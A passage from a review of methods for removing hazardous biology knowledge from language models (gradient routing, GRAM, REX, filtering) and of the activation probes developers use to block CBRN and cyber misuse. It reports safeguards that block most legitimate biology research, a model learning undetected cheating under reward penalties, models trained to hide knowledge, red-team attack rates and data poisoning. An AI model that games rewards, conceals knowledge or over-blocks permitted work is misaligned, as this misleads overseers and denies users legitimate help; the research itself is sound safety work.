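Shilov and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the labelling errors came from a real classifier. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to confine biology to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Wikipedia's own topic classifier gave each article only one label, so articles on medicine or chemistry could still contain a lot of unlabelled biology. For comparison, a weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

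The researchers converted each model's loss into the computing power that an ordinary model, trained on all the articles, would have needed to reach the same loss. A penalty of 95% means the ordinary model would have reached that loss with 5% of its training.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
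| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter did. Its penalty on general knowledge was about 6% (5% in one of the paper's calculations). The filters had negative penalties on general knowledge because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones spent more of their training on general articles.

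To test whether the biology knowledge was gone, the researchers trained each model further on a mixture that was half biology. The RMU model predicted biology as well as the ordinary model after 13 million tokens of biology text. The SGTM model and the model trained with the strict filter each needed 92 million, and the model trained with the weak filter needed 85 million. Biology made up 3.7% of the original 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million, so the SGTM model needed roughly two thirds as much biology text as the original training data contained. This is consistent with the SGTM model mostly learning the subject again, while the RMU model's much faster recovery suggests that RMU had left much of the biology in place.

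The complete model, with the reserved part still in place, should in principle be useful to trusted biologists. But under the strictest masking it was poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%, presumably because so few weights could learn from biology articles. Looser masking made the complete model much better at biology and still allowed strong removal. The experiment measured only how well the models predicted text. The models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so nobody knows how these losses would affect answers to hazardous questions.

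### GRAM: a module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Most of the team work at the company AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic. Their method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), appeared in July 2026. It adds small extra MLPs, called modules, beside the main MLP in each layer, one for each subject. The output of the combined layer is

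$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the main MLP, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is a switch set to 1 or 0. The main MLP is always on. Four modules give $2^4 = 16$ possible combinations, so a developer could turn on virology for one customer and cybersecurity for another without training a second model.

When a batch of text is about virology, the main MLP and the virology module both process it, and the module always learns from it. In the main experiments on real text, the general weights also learned from about half of these batches, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes them as frozen during such batches. This is a deliberate compromise. In tests on a small model, letting the general weights learn from every such batch instead of none made the model better at general text and at the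 subjects it was meant to keep, but left much more knowledge of the removed subjects in the model.

The small model learned from children's stories, which provide a harmless example of removal. In one story, a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring outside. With the module for alien encounters switched on, the model continued with a small, glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, the story remained fluent, but the whirring came from tiny robots working in the fields.

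To compare models, Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio. Let $L(s)$ be the loss of an ordinary model on some subject after $s$ training steps, and $L^{-1}$ the reverse, which gives the step at which the ordinary model reached a given loss. For a model $M$ with loss $\ell(M)$, compared with the fully trained ordinary model $B$,

$$\mathrm{CR}(M) = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell(M))}{L^{-1}(\ell(B))} .$$

Suppose the ordinary model's loss on texts about baking falls to 2.70 at step 12,000 and to 2.50 at step 20,000, when training ends. If a GRAM model with its baking module off has a loss of 2.70 on the same texts, its compute ratio is 12,000/20,000, or 0.60. Much of the skill of predicting a recipe is ordinary English, which the model is supposed to keep, so this ratio doesn't mean that it kept 60% of the ordinary model's knowledge of baking. The ratio is more informative when compared with that of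 a filtered model, which was trained without the labelled baking texts.

On the stories, the average ratio for removed subjects was 0.77 with GRAM and 0.78 with filtering. After a small amount of further training on those subjects, the ratios rose to 0.86 and 0.87. With MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, almost the level of a model that had never unlearned anything.

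The more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of the four subjects. GRAM again roughly matched filtering in what it kept and what it removed. It produced the five versions that the researchers compared from one training run, whereas filtering needed five. GRAM was also about as resistant as filtering to relearning the removed knowledge through further training, but that test used only about half a million tokens for each subject, little more than 1% of the subject's original training data. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge, as with filtered models.

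With complete labels, a simpler method did about as well as GRAM in this test. The researchers trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small removable add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each subject. The adapters worked less well when several were switched on together, while GRAM's modules could be combined freely. A developer who has complete labels and wants to switch on only one subject at a time would therefore gain little from GRAM.

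The methods differed more when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels and trained a 400-million-parameter version. The filter and the adapters had to treat unlabelled text as general text, so the main model learned from it. GRAM let every part of the model learn from it. With all the modules off, the compute ratio on the subjects meant for removal was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for the other two methods. Absorption is the likely explanation for this difference, though the researchers haven't tested it directly. GRAM's ratio on general text was slightly lower, 0.96 compared with 0.99. The labels were also removed regardless of how hard the text was to recognise.

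### REX: moving knowledge in a finished model

SGTM and GRAM have to be in place from the start of training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to get a similar result with existing models. Their method, REX (October 2026), applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Each layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 256 experts and uses eight of them for each token, plus a shared expert that is always on.

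REX begins by adding new experts to each layer. To decide which existing experts to copy, it compares how often the router picks each one on hazardous and on general text:

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{hazardous}} - f_i^{\text{general}} .$$

REX copies the eight experts whose use rises most from ordinary text to text about the target topic, and weakens the originals. If the topic were baking, an expert that the router picks for 3% of tokens in ordinary text and 12% in baking manuals would have a difference of 9 percentage points. An expert picked for 29% and 30% would have a difference of only 1 point.

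Further training then separates hazardous knowledge from general knowledge. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, while general text can't use them and changes only the old ones. The hazardous knowledge in the old experts therefore gets no reinforcement and tends to fade. Extra terms in the loss train the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and keep other tokens away from them. Finally, the developer removes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

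Jin and colleagues applied REX to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and then removed the experts. Removing them lowered the model's WMDP biology score from 80.8% to 32.4% and its MMLU score by 2.9 points. REX and the removal together lowered MMLU by 5.2 points from the original model.

| Version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| REX, new experts attached | 80.8 | 80.1 |
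| New experts removed, before RMU | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| New experts removed, then RMU | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| The same light RMU on the original, without REX | 41.6 | 81.8 |

Jin and colleagues argue that the hazardous knowledge must be stored in the new experts, because attaching them raises the score from 32.4% to 80.8% and nothing else differs between the two versions. This seems too strong, because before the RMU step the model still scored 62.9% without the new experts, so much of the knowledge was in the remaining weights. RMU then disrupted those weights, and the new experts may restore the score partly by giving biology text a way around the disruption. The new experts did hold something specific, though. On another model, Intern-S2, removing them lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at about 79%.

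Jin and colleagues tested whether ordinary fine-tuning, the kind developers use to make a model follow instructions, would bring back biology knowledge. They left life-science material out of the fine-tuning data, so any biology that came back had probably been in the weights already. After 250 million tokens, the WMDP biology score of a model treated with a fully tuned version of RMU had risen from 44.1% to 78.3%, while REX's had risen only from 32.4% to 42.8%.

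For this result, the researchers attached the new experts during fine-tuning and removed them afterwards. The model's developer can do that before release, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the new experts and can only fine-tune what is there. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the reduced model directly, its score rose to 63.0%, almost exactly the 62.9% it had before RMU. Intern-S2 also recovered, scoring 64.3% before RMU and 64.6% after fine-tuning. A third model, Gemma 4, recovered only partly, reaching 55.7% compared with 70.2% before RMU.

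In the first two models, fine-tuning seems to have undone the RMU step but not the effect of removing the experts. For Qwen, the lasting effect is about 20 points, roughly a third of the 58 points by which the original model beat chance. This is still better than RMU alone, whose effect almost disappeared after fine-tuning.

 

REX also removed much legitimate scientific knowledge. On Intern-S2, the reduced model scored 68.2% on the ten MMLU subjects closest to biology and health, compared with 85.8% after the light RMU alone. On all the other subjects, the two scored within about a point of each other.

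### What the developer has to know beforehand

These methods lend considerable support to critics of searching for knowledge after training. SGTM and GRAM work because the developer chooses where virology knowledge will go, so they don't need a feature map or causal trace to find it. REX searches a finished model, though only by counting which experts the router picks, and it removes knowledge the least effectively of the three. Jin and colleagues found that some of the knowledge stayed in the original experts, and they attribute another part to attention and the shared experts, which the relocation step doesn't change. This fits the earlier evidence that models store facts in several places.

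Interpretability could still help check whether the removal worked. After deleting a module, a developer could probe the remaining model for the subject and compare the results with those from a small filtered model trained for this purpose. This is easier than locating the knowledge, because the developer already knows what should be missing and has an example of a model that lacks it.

The developer also has to name the hazardous subjects before training begins. If a new kind of misuse is discovered after training, no module exists for it, and the relevant knowledge is in the general weights. Amodei hoped that interpretability would reveal dangerous knowledge that nobody had listed, but gradient routing does not help with that. Absorption makes up for missing labels only when there are enough labelled examples to make part of the model specialize in the subject.

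Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for filtering or GRAM to separate them cleanly, even with perfect labels.

SGTM and GRAM require a developer to change the most expensive stage of building a model, and a mistake there could cost far more than a failed attempt at unlearning. Roland and colleagues expect that using GRAM in production would take significant engineering work, and they don't know whether later training to follow instructions would strengthen or erode the separation. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. For a single open-weight release with good labels, filtering is simpler and removes about as much hazardous knowledge. Modules make more sense for a company that wants to keep the full model for vetted users, or one that can't trust its classifier to find most of the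 hazardous text.

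## Do results from small models carry over to frontier systems?

Most of these results come from models much smaller than the strongest current ones. The table lists the largest model in the main published studies of each kind.

| Kind of result | Largest model | Parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | Claude 3 Sonnet | Not published | Anthropic, 2024 |
| Neuron audit | Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | Cammarata |
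| Removal by suppressing features | Llama 3.1 8B, LLaDA-8B | 8 billion | CRISP; *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* |
| Removable modules, present from the start of training | GRAM's largest test model | 5 billion | Roland and colleagues |
| Removable modules, added to a finished model | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | Jin and colleagues |
| Data filtering, compared with an unfiltered twin | *Deep Ignorance* models | 6.9 billion | O’Brien and colleagues |

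The first row is uncertain, because Anthropic hasn't published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and other groups may have mapped larger models since 2024. Still, researchers have clearly read features in larger models than they have removed them from. The feature map covered a leading commercial model of its day, but nobody seems to have published feature-based removal on a model much above 8 billion parameters.

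For comparison, the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. It trained on 17 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters times tokens. If GRAM's largest model had 20 tokens per parameter, as the 800-million-parameter version did, then Trinity Large used about

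$$\frac{13 \times 10^{9} \times 17 \times 10^{12}}{5 \times 10^{9} \times 100 \times 10^{9}} \approx 440$$

times as much compute. For the SGTM model trained on Wikipedia, the same calculation gives about 235,000. The strongest commercial models presumably used more again. REX is much closer to current practice, because it starts from finished models that other developers trained at full scale, but it also left more of the knowledge behind than the methods that start from scratch.

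### Experiments on scale

The SGTM and GRAM studies both varied model size to see whether removal gets easier or harder. Rathi and Radford did the same for filtering in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using models that spanned about two orders of magnitude in size. They report that filtering becomes more effective as models grow.

Shilov and colleagues repeated their test with English and Spanish stories on models from 8 million to 64 million parameters, giving the larger models proportionately more text. They measured leakage, which is how much Spanish the model kept from unlabelled text after they deleted the reserved weights. Larger models leaked less at every share of unlabelled Spanish tested. In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. The reserved part was one attention head and 64 neurons in each layer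 at every size, so it was a smaller share of the larger models' weights.

This is encouraging, but the range is narrow, and Spanish is probably easier to separate from English than virology is from the rest of biology. Leakage is also a ratio, so it can fall while the model learns more of the unwanted subject. In the run described earlier, 144 million unlabelled tokens had the effect of 965,000 ordinary ones. Suppose a developer trains on 100 times as much text and leakage falls sevenfold, from 0.007 to 0.001. The model then learns as much as it would from 14.4 million ordinary tokens, about 15 times as much as before. Leakage would have to fall as fast as the training data grows for the amount learned to stay constant.

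Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with ordinary and filtered models for comparison. Text on four special subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp) was always 1% as large as the general text. They kept virology and removed the other three. GRAM performed much like filtering at every size. With both methods, performance on general text and virology stayed near that of the ordinary model, while performance on the removed subjects fell further behind it as the models grew.

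Roland and colleagues suggest an explanation for the widening. A small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, and a filtered model can learn that from other text. A larger model has already learned most of this, so more of its improvement comes from the subject itself.

If that is right, the wider gap doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less. Suppose a small unfiltered model has a loss of 3.50 on texts about baking and a filtered model of the same size has 3.55, while a large unfiltered model has 2.50 and its filtered counterpart has 2.70. The gap has grown from 0.05 to 0.20, but the large filtered model still predicts texts about baking far better than the small model that was trained on them. The risk of misuse depends on how much a model can do, and the gap between it and an unfiltered model is only a rough guide to that.

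Resistance to retraining also improved with model size, but partly because of how the test was designed. Roland and colleagues retrained every model on the same half a million tokens per subject. By the same rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is about a fifth of what the smallest model would have seen on each subject, but only 0.2% for the largest. The test is realistic for an attacker with a fixed supply of text, who would face the same declining fraction, but it provides little evidence about an attacker who can collect more.

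Roland and colleagues say they haven't verified that the trends continue at frontier scale, and there are other reasons for caution. They trained each model only once at 2 billion parameters and above, so they can't say how much those results would vary between runs. At 5 billion, GRAM's performance on virology jumped above the trend. They attribute this to settings that suit some sizes better than others, and a dotted line on their graph shows their guess at the correct value. They measured loss on text rather than success at tasks, and none of the models had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

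The scaling experiment also assumed that every text had a correct label, so it didn't test how well GRAM works when labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues tested missing labels at several model sizes, but only up to 64 million parameters. Roland and colleagues tested them at a single size, below a billion parameters. So it isn't yet known whether gradient routing's main advantage over filtering, that it handles missing labels better, holds in models with billions of parameters.

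The nearest evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, rather than weapons-related knowledge. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that it could cheat on in three ways, only one of which their monitor could detect. When they penalised detected cheating, the model learned another kind and used it on about 26% of attempts. When they instead used gradient routing to let flagged attempts change only a removable set of neurons, and then deleted those neurons, cheating fell to nearly zero. A version of the method also worked on a 32-billion-parameter model trained on coding transcripts.

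This matters because the monitor's errors were systematic, like those of a real classifier. But the 8-billion-parameter model never developed a habit of cheating in the ways the monitor missed, so the removable neurons had little to absorb. A habit learned in a short final stage of training is also likely to be easier to isolate than knowledge learned from text throughout pretraining.

### Reasons to expect better results in larger models

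Larger models may have cleaner units, because having more neurons reduces the need for each one to do several jobs. Cammarata's figures for GPT-2 XL and the much larger Qwen3-32B are consistent with this, but the two audits count different things, and the models also differ in age, design and training data. Arora and colleagues' favourable results for neurons come from models of around 8 billion parameters and don't establish a trend either.

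Developers might instead train models to have neurons that are easier to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model trained to have only a few neurons active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used it to predict which of 20 new texts would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, which the paper reports as a 43% improvement over an ordinary model with the same loss. This implies a score of about 61% for the ordinary model, where guessing would give 50%. The neurons the paper describes respond to things like loud noises and the moral at the end of a story, so the evidence comes from simple text. The result shows that training can make neurons easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that increasing a model's size has the same effect.

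Labelling is a more solid reason for optimism. A language model has already written descriptions for all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and these scored slightly higher on an automated measure than descriptions by people. Larger models have more neurons to label, but each description costs less as the models that write them get cheaper and better. A frontier developer could probably afford to label every neuron in its own model. Describing what neurons do in combination is a much larger problem, because the number of combinations grows far faster than the number of neurons.

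Mixture-of-experts designs might also offer ready-made boundaries. Jin and colleagues found some sign of this before any training. In each layer, they copied the eight experts most used for biology text relative to general text. The copies received 17–27% of the router's weight on biology text, although eight experts are only 3–6% of the total in these models. Relocation training raised their share to 65–76%. On cybersecurity, with less text to train on, the share rose only from 15–22% to 35–47%.

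The router favours some experts for biology, and training can strengthen that preference, but it still falls well short of a clean separation. Deleting the new experts left much of the biology knowledge behind, and Roland and colleagues cite earlier work in which routers that weren't trained to separate subjects didn't do so reliably. Rathi and Radford argue more generally that models aren't organised in a way that suits the precise removal of knowledge.

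### Doubts about finding knowledge

The compute needed to train a feature dictionary rises steeply as the dictionary covers rarer subjects. Suppose a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the concept ranked 340 millionth is a tenth as common as the one ranked 34 millionth. To reach the rarer concept, a researcher needs a dictionary with ten times as many features, and about ten times as much text for the concept to appear as many times. If training compute is proportional to both dictionary size and the amount of text, it rises a hundredfold. Better algorithms would reduce this, but each extension would still add concepts that matter less to the training loss.

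This problem is worse in larger models because they learn more rare facts of the kind that the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries already missed. Studying neurons avoids the problem. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks don't divide naturally into neurons, attention heads or layers. If so, even a complete list of neurons might be an awkward way to list what the model knows.

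Maps also go out of date, because a dictionary describes one model and a developer that releases several models a year needs a new one for each. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) says researchers moved away from reading neurons directly partly because the readings didn't carry over from one study to the next. The paper proposes a standard procedure, with a fixed set of test texts and a stated unit, that researchers could repeat on a later checkpoint or on another model with the same design. This would let them compare models, but a map of one model still wouldn't be valid for another.

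Later training could also, in principle, move knowledge after someone has mapped it, but this seems less worrying given the 2025 finding, mentioned earlier, that the places where models store facts stay mostly the same after pretraining.

A harder problem is that researchers have no independent record of the knowledge a frontier model contains. Without an otherwise identical model that lacks the weapons-related knowledge, they have to infer what is there from the model's behaviour and activations, which are the same things they are trying to check.

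*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* uses a model's activations to score whether it recognises the right answer, and compares that score with the score on questions the model is known not to know. Models trained to hide their knowledge scored 0.85 on the questions they were concealing, against about 0.30 on unknown ones, so concealment didn't defeat the test. After unlearning with RMU, the score of Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for unknown questions, so by this measure the knowledge was gone. But retraining experiments on other models have repeatedly shown that most knowledge survives RMU, so a score near the baseline doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

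The baseline may be hard to obtain for a frontier model. It requires questions that the model can't answer but that otherwise resemble the ones it can, and few such questions exist for a model trained on most of the public text on a subject. Invented facts are one substitute, though a model may respond differently to an invented name than to a real one it never learned. Public benchmarks are also becoming less useful for measuring how much more a stronger model knows. The original Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, already scores 83.2% on WMDP biology.

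### Doubts about removing it

Removal results don't transfer reliably even between models of similar size. Jin and colleagues tried nine existing unlearning methods on three mixture-of-experts models with 26 to 35 billion parameters, tuning each method separately for each model. Gradient difference, which Deeb and Roger had also tested, lowered the WMDP biology score of Google's Gemma 4 from 78.9% to 28.6%, but lowered Qwen3.5's only from 83.2% to 81.0%. Two of the nine methods, including gradient ascent, badly damaged the model in all six combinations of model and subject. RMU was usable in all six, but the amount it removed varied considerably.

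The rule behind SGTM was also less effective in a finished model than in one trained from scratch. When Jin and colleagues trained new experts in Intern-S2 using only that rule and then deleted those experts, the biology score fell from 83.4% to 68.4%. With their full relocation method, it fell to 64.3%. The rule stops new biology text from changing the old experts, but in a finished model those experts already hold a lot of biology knowledge. A developer who wants results like SGTM's at frontier scale would therefore probably have to train the model from scratch.

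Post-training, the further training that developers do after pretraining, is a serious threat to anything that unlearning achieves. In the fine-tuning test described earlier, Jin and colleagues also measured how much of each method's removal survived:

$$\text{kept share} = \frac{W_{\text{original}} - W_{\text{after}}}{W_{\text{original}} - W_{\text{before}}},$$

where $W$ is the WMDP score of the original model or of the unlearned model before or after the extra training. Gradient difference had looked better than REX on Gemma 4, but its biology score then rose from 28.6% to 77.4%. The kept share was 1.5 points out of 50.3, or about 3%. RMU did better on cybersecurity in Qwen3.5, where the score rose from 27.5% to 40.6% and the kept share was 56%. REX kept at least 52% in biology and at least 78% in cybersecurity, provided that the developer did the extra training with the new experts attached.

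Two mechanisms could explain the recovery. First, methods such as RMU mostly add a disturbance, which ordinary training may undo because the same weights also process general text. Second, a model can quickly relearn a deleted concept by repurposing remaining neurons with a similar meaning, according to a 2024 study by Lo and colleagues cited in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (Sondej and Yang, 2025). If larger models have more such neurons, they may recover faster, though the study as cited doesn't settle this.

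A company that hosts its own model can avoid some of this by removing the knowledge after all other training. That doesn't help with an open-weight model, because other people will train it further.

This problem affects filtering and removable modules much less, but they depend on labels, and labelling errors may matter more as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite research by Souly and others on data poisoning, which means planting documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. Souly and others found that the number of planted documents needed stayed roughly constant as models got larger. If the same holds for hazardous facts, a filter has to miss a smaller share of them as models grow to give the same protection.

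If 0.1% of a 17-trillion-token training set is relevant to a hazardous subject and a filter catches 98% of that, it still misses 340 million tokens. That is more than the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to retrain their filtered models. The comparison is rough, since many of the missed documents would probably be marginal or repetitive. The poisoning result is also an imperfect guide, because planted documents teach a model one simple response, while a field of virology contains many different facts. Rathi and Radford's finding that token-level filtering can tolerate noisy labels also suggests that missed documents may matter less. But frontier developers increasingly filter their training data, according to Shilov and colleagues, so it would be valuable to know how many missed documents it takes to teach a large model a specific fact. An experiment with invented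 facts at several model sizes could answer that fairly directly.

### Doubts that apply even to filtering

A model that never saw a fact may still be able to work it out. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev predicted the density and atomic weight of an undiscovered element from the properties of its neighbours in the periodic table. Chemists found the element, gallium, four years later, and his figures were close. A model trained on chemistry without any mention of gallium might do the same, but it couldn't work out the element's name or discoverer, because nothing else in chemistry determines them.

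How much this matters depends on the kind of fact a developer wants to remove. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) notes that unlearning has shown promise for privacy and data removal. Private facts such as phone numbers are usually impossible to deduce, but scientific facts often follow, at least in part, from other facts.

Small models are a poor guide to whether a stronger model can rebuild a missing fact, because success in a long chain of reasoning depends heavily on the reliability of each step. If a deduction takes ten steps, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time reaches the correct answer about 11% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. A developer could find that a filtered test model never rebuilds the fact, apply the same filter to a much stronger model, and find that it does.

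The standard tests also tend not to measure how well a model can deduce missing knowledge. Deeb and Roger's retraining test uses facts that don't follow from one another, so a model can't deduce the missing ones from the rest. The SGTM and GRAM experiments measured next-token prediction, which doesn't give a model a chance to reason at length.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often filtered models rebuild hazardous knowledge, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Some deductions also require experiments. A model might narrow a missing laboratory detail to five plausible values and need an experiment to choose between them. Agents performed poorly at choosing the next experiment in *LabBench*, which suggests that this was still a limit in 2026, though probably not one to rely on for long.

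The other way to get around any removal is to give the model the information. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with filtered models that matched unfiltered ones in size and training settings. Their best filters had brought WMDP biology scores close to chance, but the filtered models could still use the relevant information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. The researchers concluded that developers need other safeguards alongside filtering. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness.

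Filtering removes facts but not the ability to read, so a filtered model can still use information it is given. This probably matters more for frontier systems than for the models in the test. Current assistants can search the web and take in long documents, and a stronger model should be better than a 7-billion-parameter one at combining several technical papers. The test is therefore more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it.

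Removal still has some value here because someone has to find the document. A user who doesn't know that a technique exists won't know to search for it, and a model that wasn't trained on it can't suggest it by name. A company that hosts its model can also screen search results and user uploads, but with an open-weight model the user controls both.

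## What do frontier developers use interpretability for when they guard against weapons misuse?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models on servers they control, so they can leave hazardous knowledge in a model and restrict who can retrieve it. Their publications suggest that they mostly do this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model, so both contain the same knowledge of virology. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

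### How developers assess and limit weapons-related capability

Each company's safety framework sets capability levels that call for stronger safeguards. In biology, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could help novices make known threats and "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the company's first Critical rating, for cybersecurity. The newer GPT-6.2 models are Critical in cybersecurity too, and High in biology and chemistry, according to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each level has a mitigation approach and recommended security levels, as the newsletter frontierrisk explains in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework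 v3.1*.

Developers use question sets, computer-based tasks and trials with experts to decide which level a model has reached. In Anthropic's trial of Mythos 5.2, teams had 16 hours for a demanding scientific task, and one of the two scenarios concerned viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how novel an idea was. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2, the company's second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but complained that nobody outside the company knows what result would have counted as reaching it.

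Outside testers sometimes get a version of the model with fewer safeguards. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off its biology content filters so that the testers could measure the model's knowledge without the filters blocking its answers. All these assessments examine what the model writes or does.

Developers limit use in several layers by training models to refuse, running classifiers on conversations, watching accounts for suspicious patterns and giving vetted users more access. These layers also block legitimate work. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% in August, while still barring virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 but still blocked most biology research tasks,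 according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). A weaker model, Opus 5, answers the blocked biology requests instead.

Data filtering is less prominent in these documents. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mentions filters for personal information and for "harmful or sensitive content", with sexual material as the example. OpenAI doesn't say there whether it excludes documents about virology.

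Among these safeguards, only some of the classifiers use the model's internal activations. These are probes, the simple classifiers introduced earlier, and they have moved from research into use.

### Anthropic's probe for CBRN requests

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about CBRN weapons. A linear probe reads Claude's activations as it writes. At token $t$ it computes a score

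$$z_t = w \cdot h_t + b,$$

where $h_t$ is a vector of activations, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training. In the version the team analysed most closely, $h_t$ joined the activations from every layer, which worked better than using fewer. Training averages the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word can't condemn a whole answer.

The probe has to judge an answer before it is finished, but the training labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations open with the same question about growing yeast, and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening, even though the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's share of the loss by

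$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{s} \exp(\bar z_s/\tau)},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weight concentrates. If three tokens score −2, −2 and 4, the third gets 99.5% of the weight. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless at almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation costs it a lot.

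The probe needs little extra computation because Claude has already computed the activations. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

On about 7,000 conversations where people tried to extract CBRN information, the probe missed about 1.4% of the harmful answers. That nearly matched a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores worked better than using either alone. The probe's errors overlapped less with the Haiku classifier's errors than those of a second separate classifier did, so the probe seems to detect something that classifiers that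 use only the text miss.

The final system runs the probe on every conversation and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. In a month of trials on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. It used about 40 times less computing power than a single large classifier reading everything. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for a system published in 2025, but their own version of that older design flagged only 0.073%, so the improvement over that version is much smaller.

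The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. People spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, we would expect about four. A classifier that takes more compute to run had let through two in 226,000, a difference too small to show which of the two is more robust.

### Google's and OpenAI's probes

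*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) focuses on cyberattacks, where harmful requests look much like routine requests from people defending computer systems. Its findings informed probes that Google DeepMind now uses in Gemini. These probes read the user's prompt, not the model's answer.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. A standard probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so it can miss a short harmful passage. If the passage's ten tokens each score 8 and all the others score −1, the average is 3.5 in a 20-token prompt but −0.91 in a 1,000-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that instead takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, which would be 8 in both prompts.

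| Classifier | Overall error | Attacks missed in long prompts | Disguised attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard averaging probe | 6.18% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 11.4% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 6.7% |

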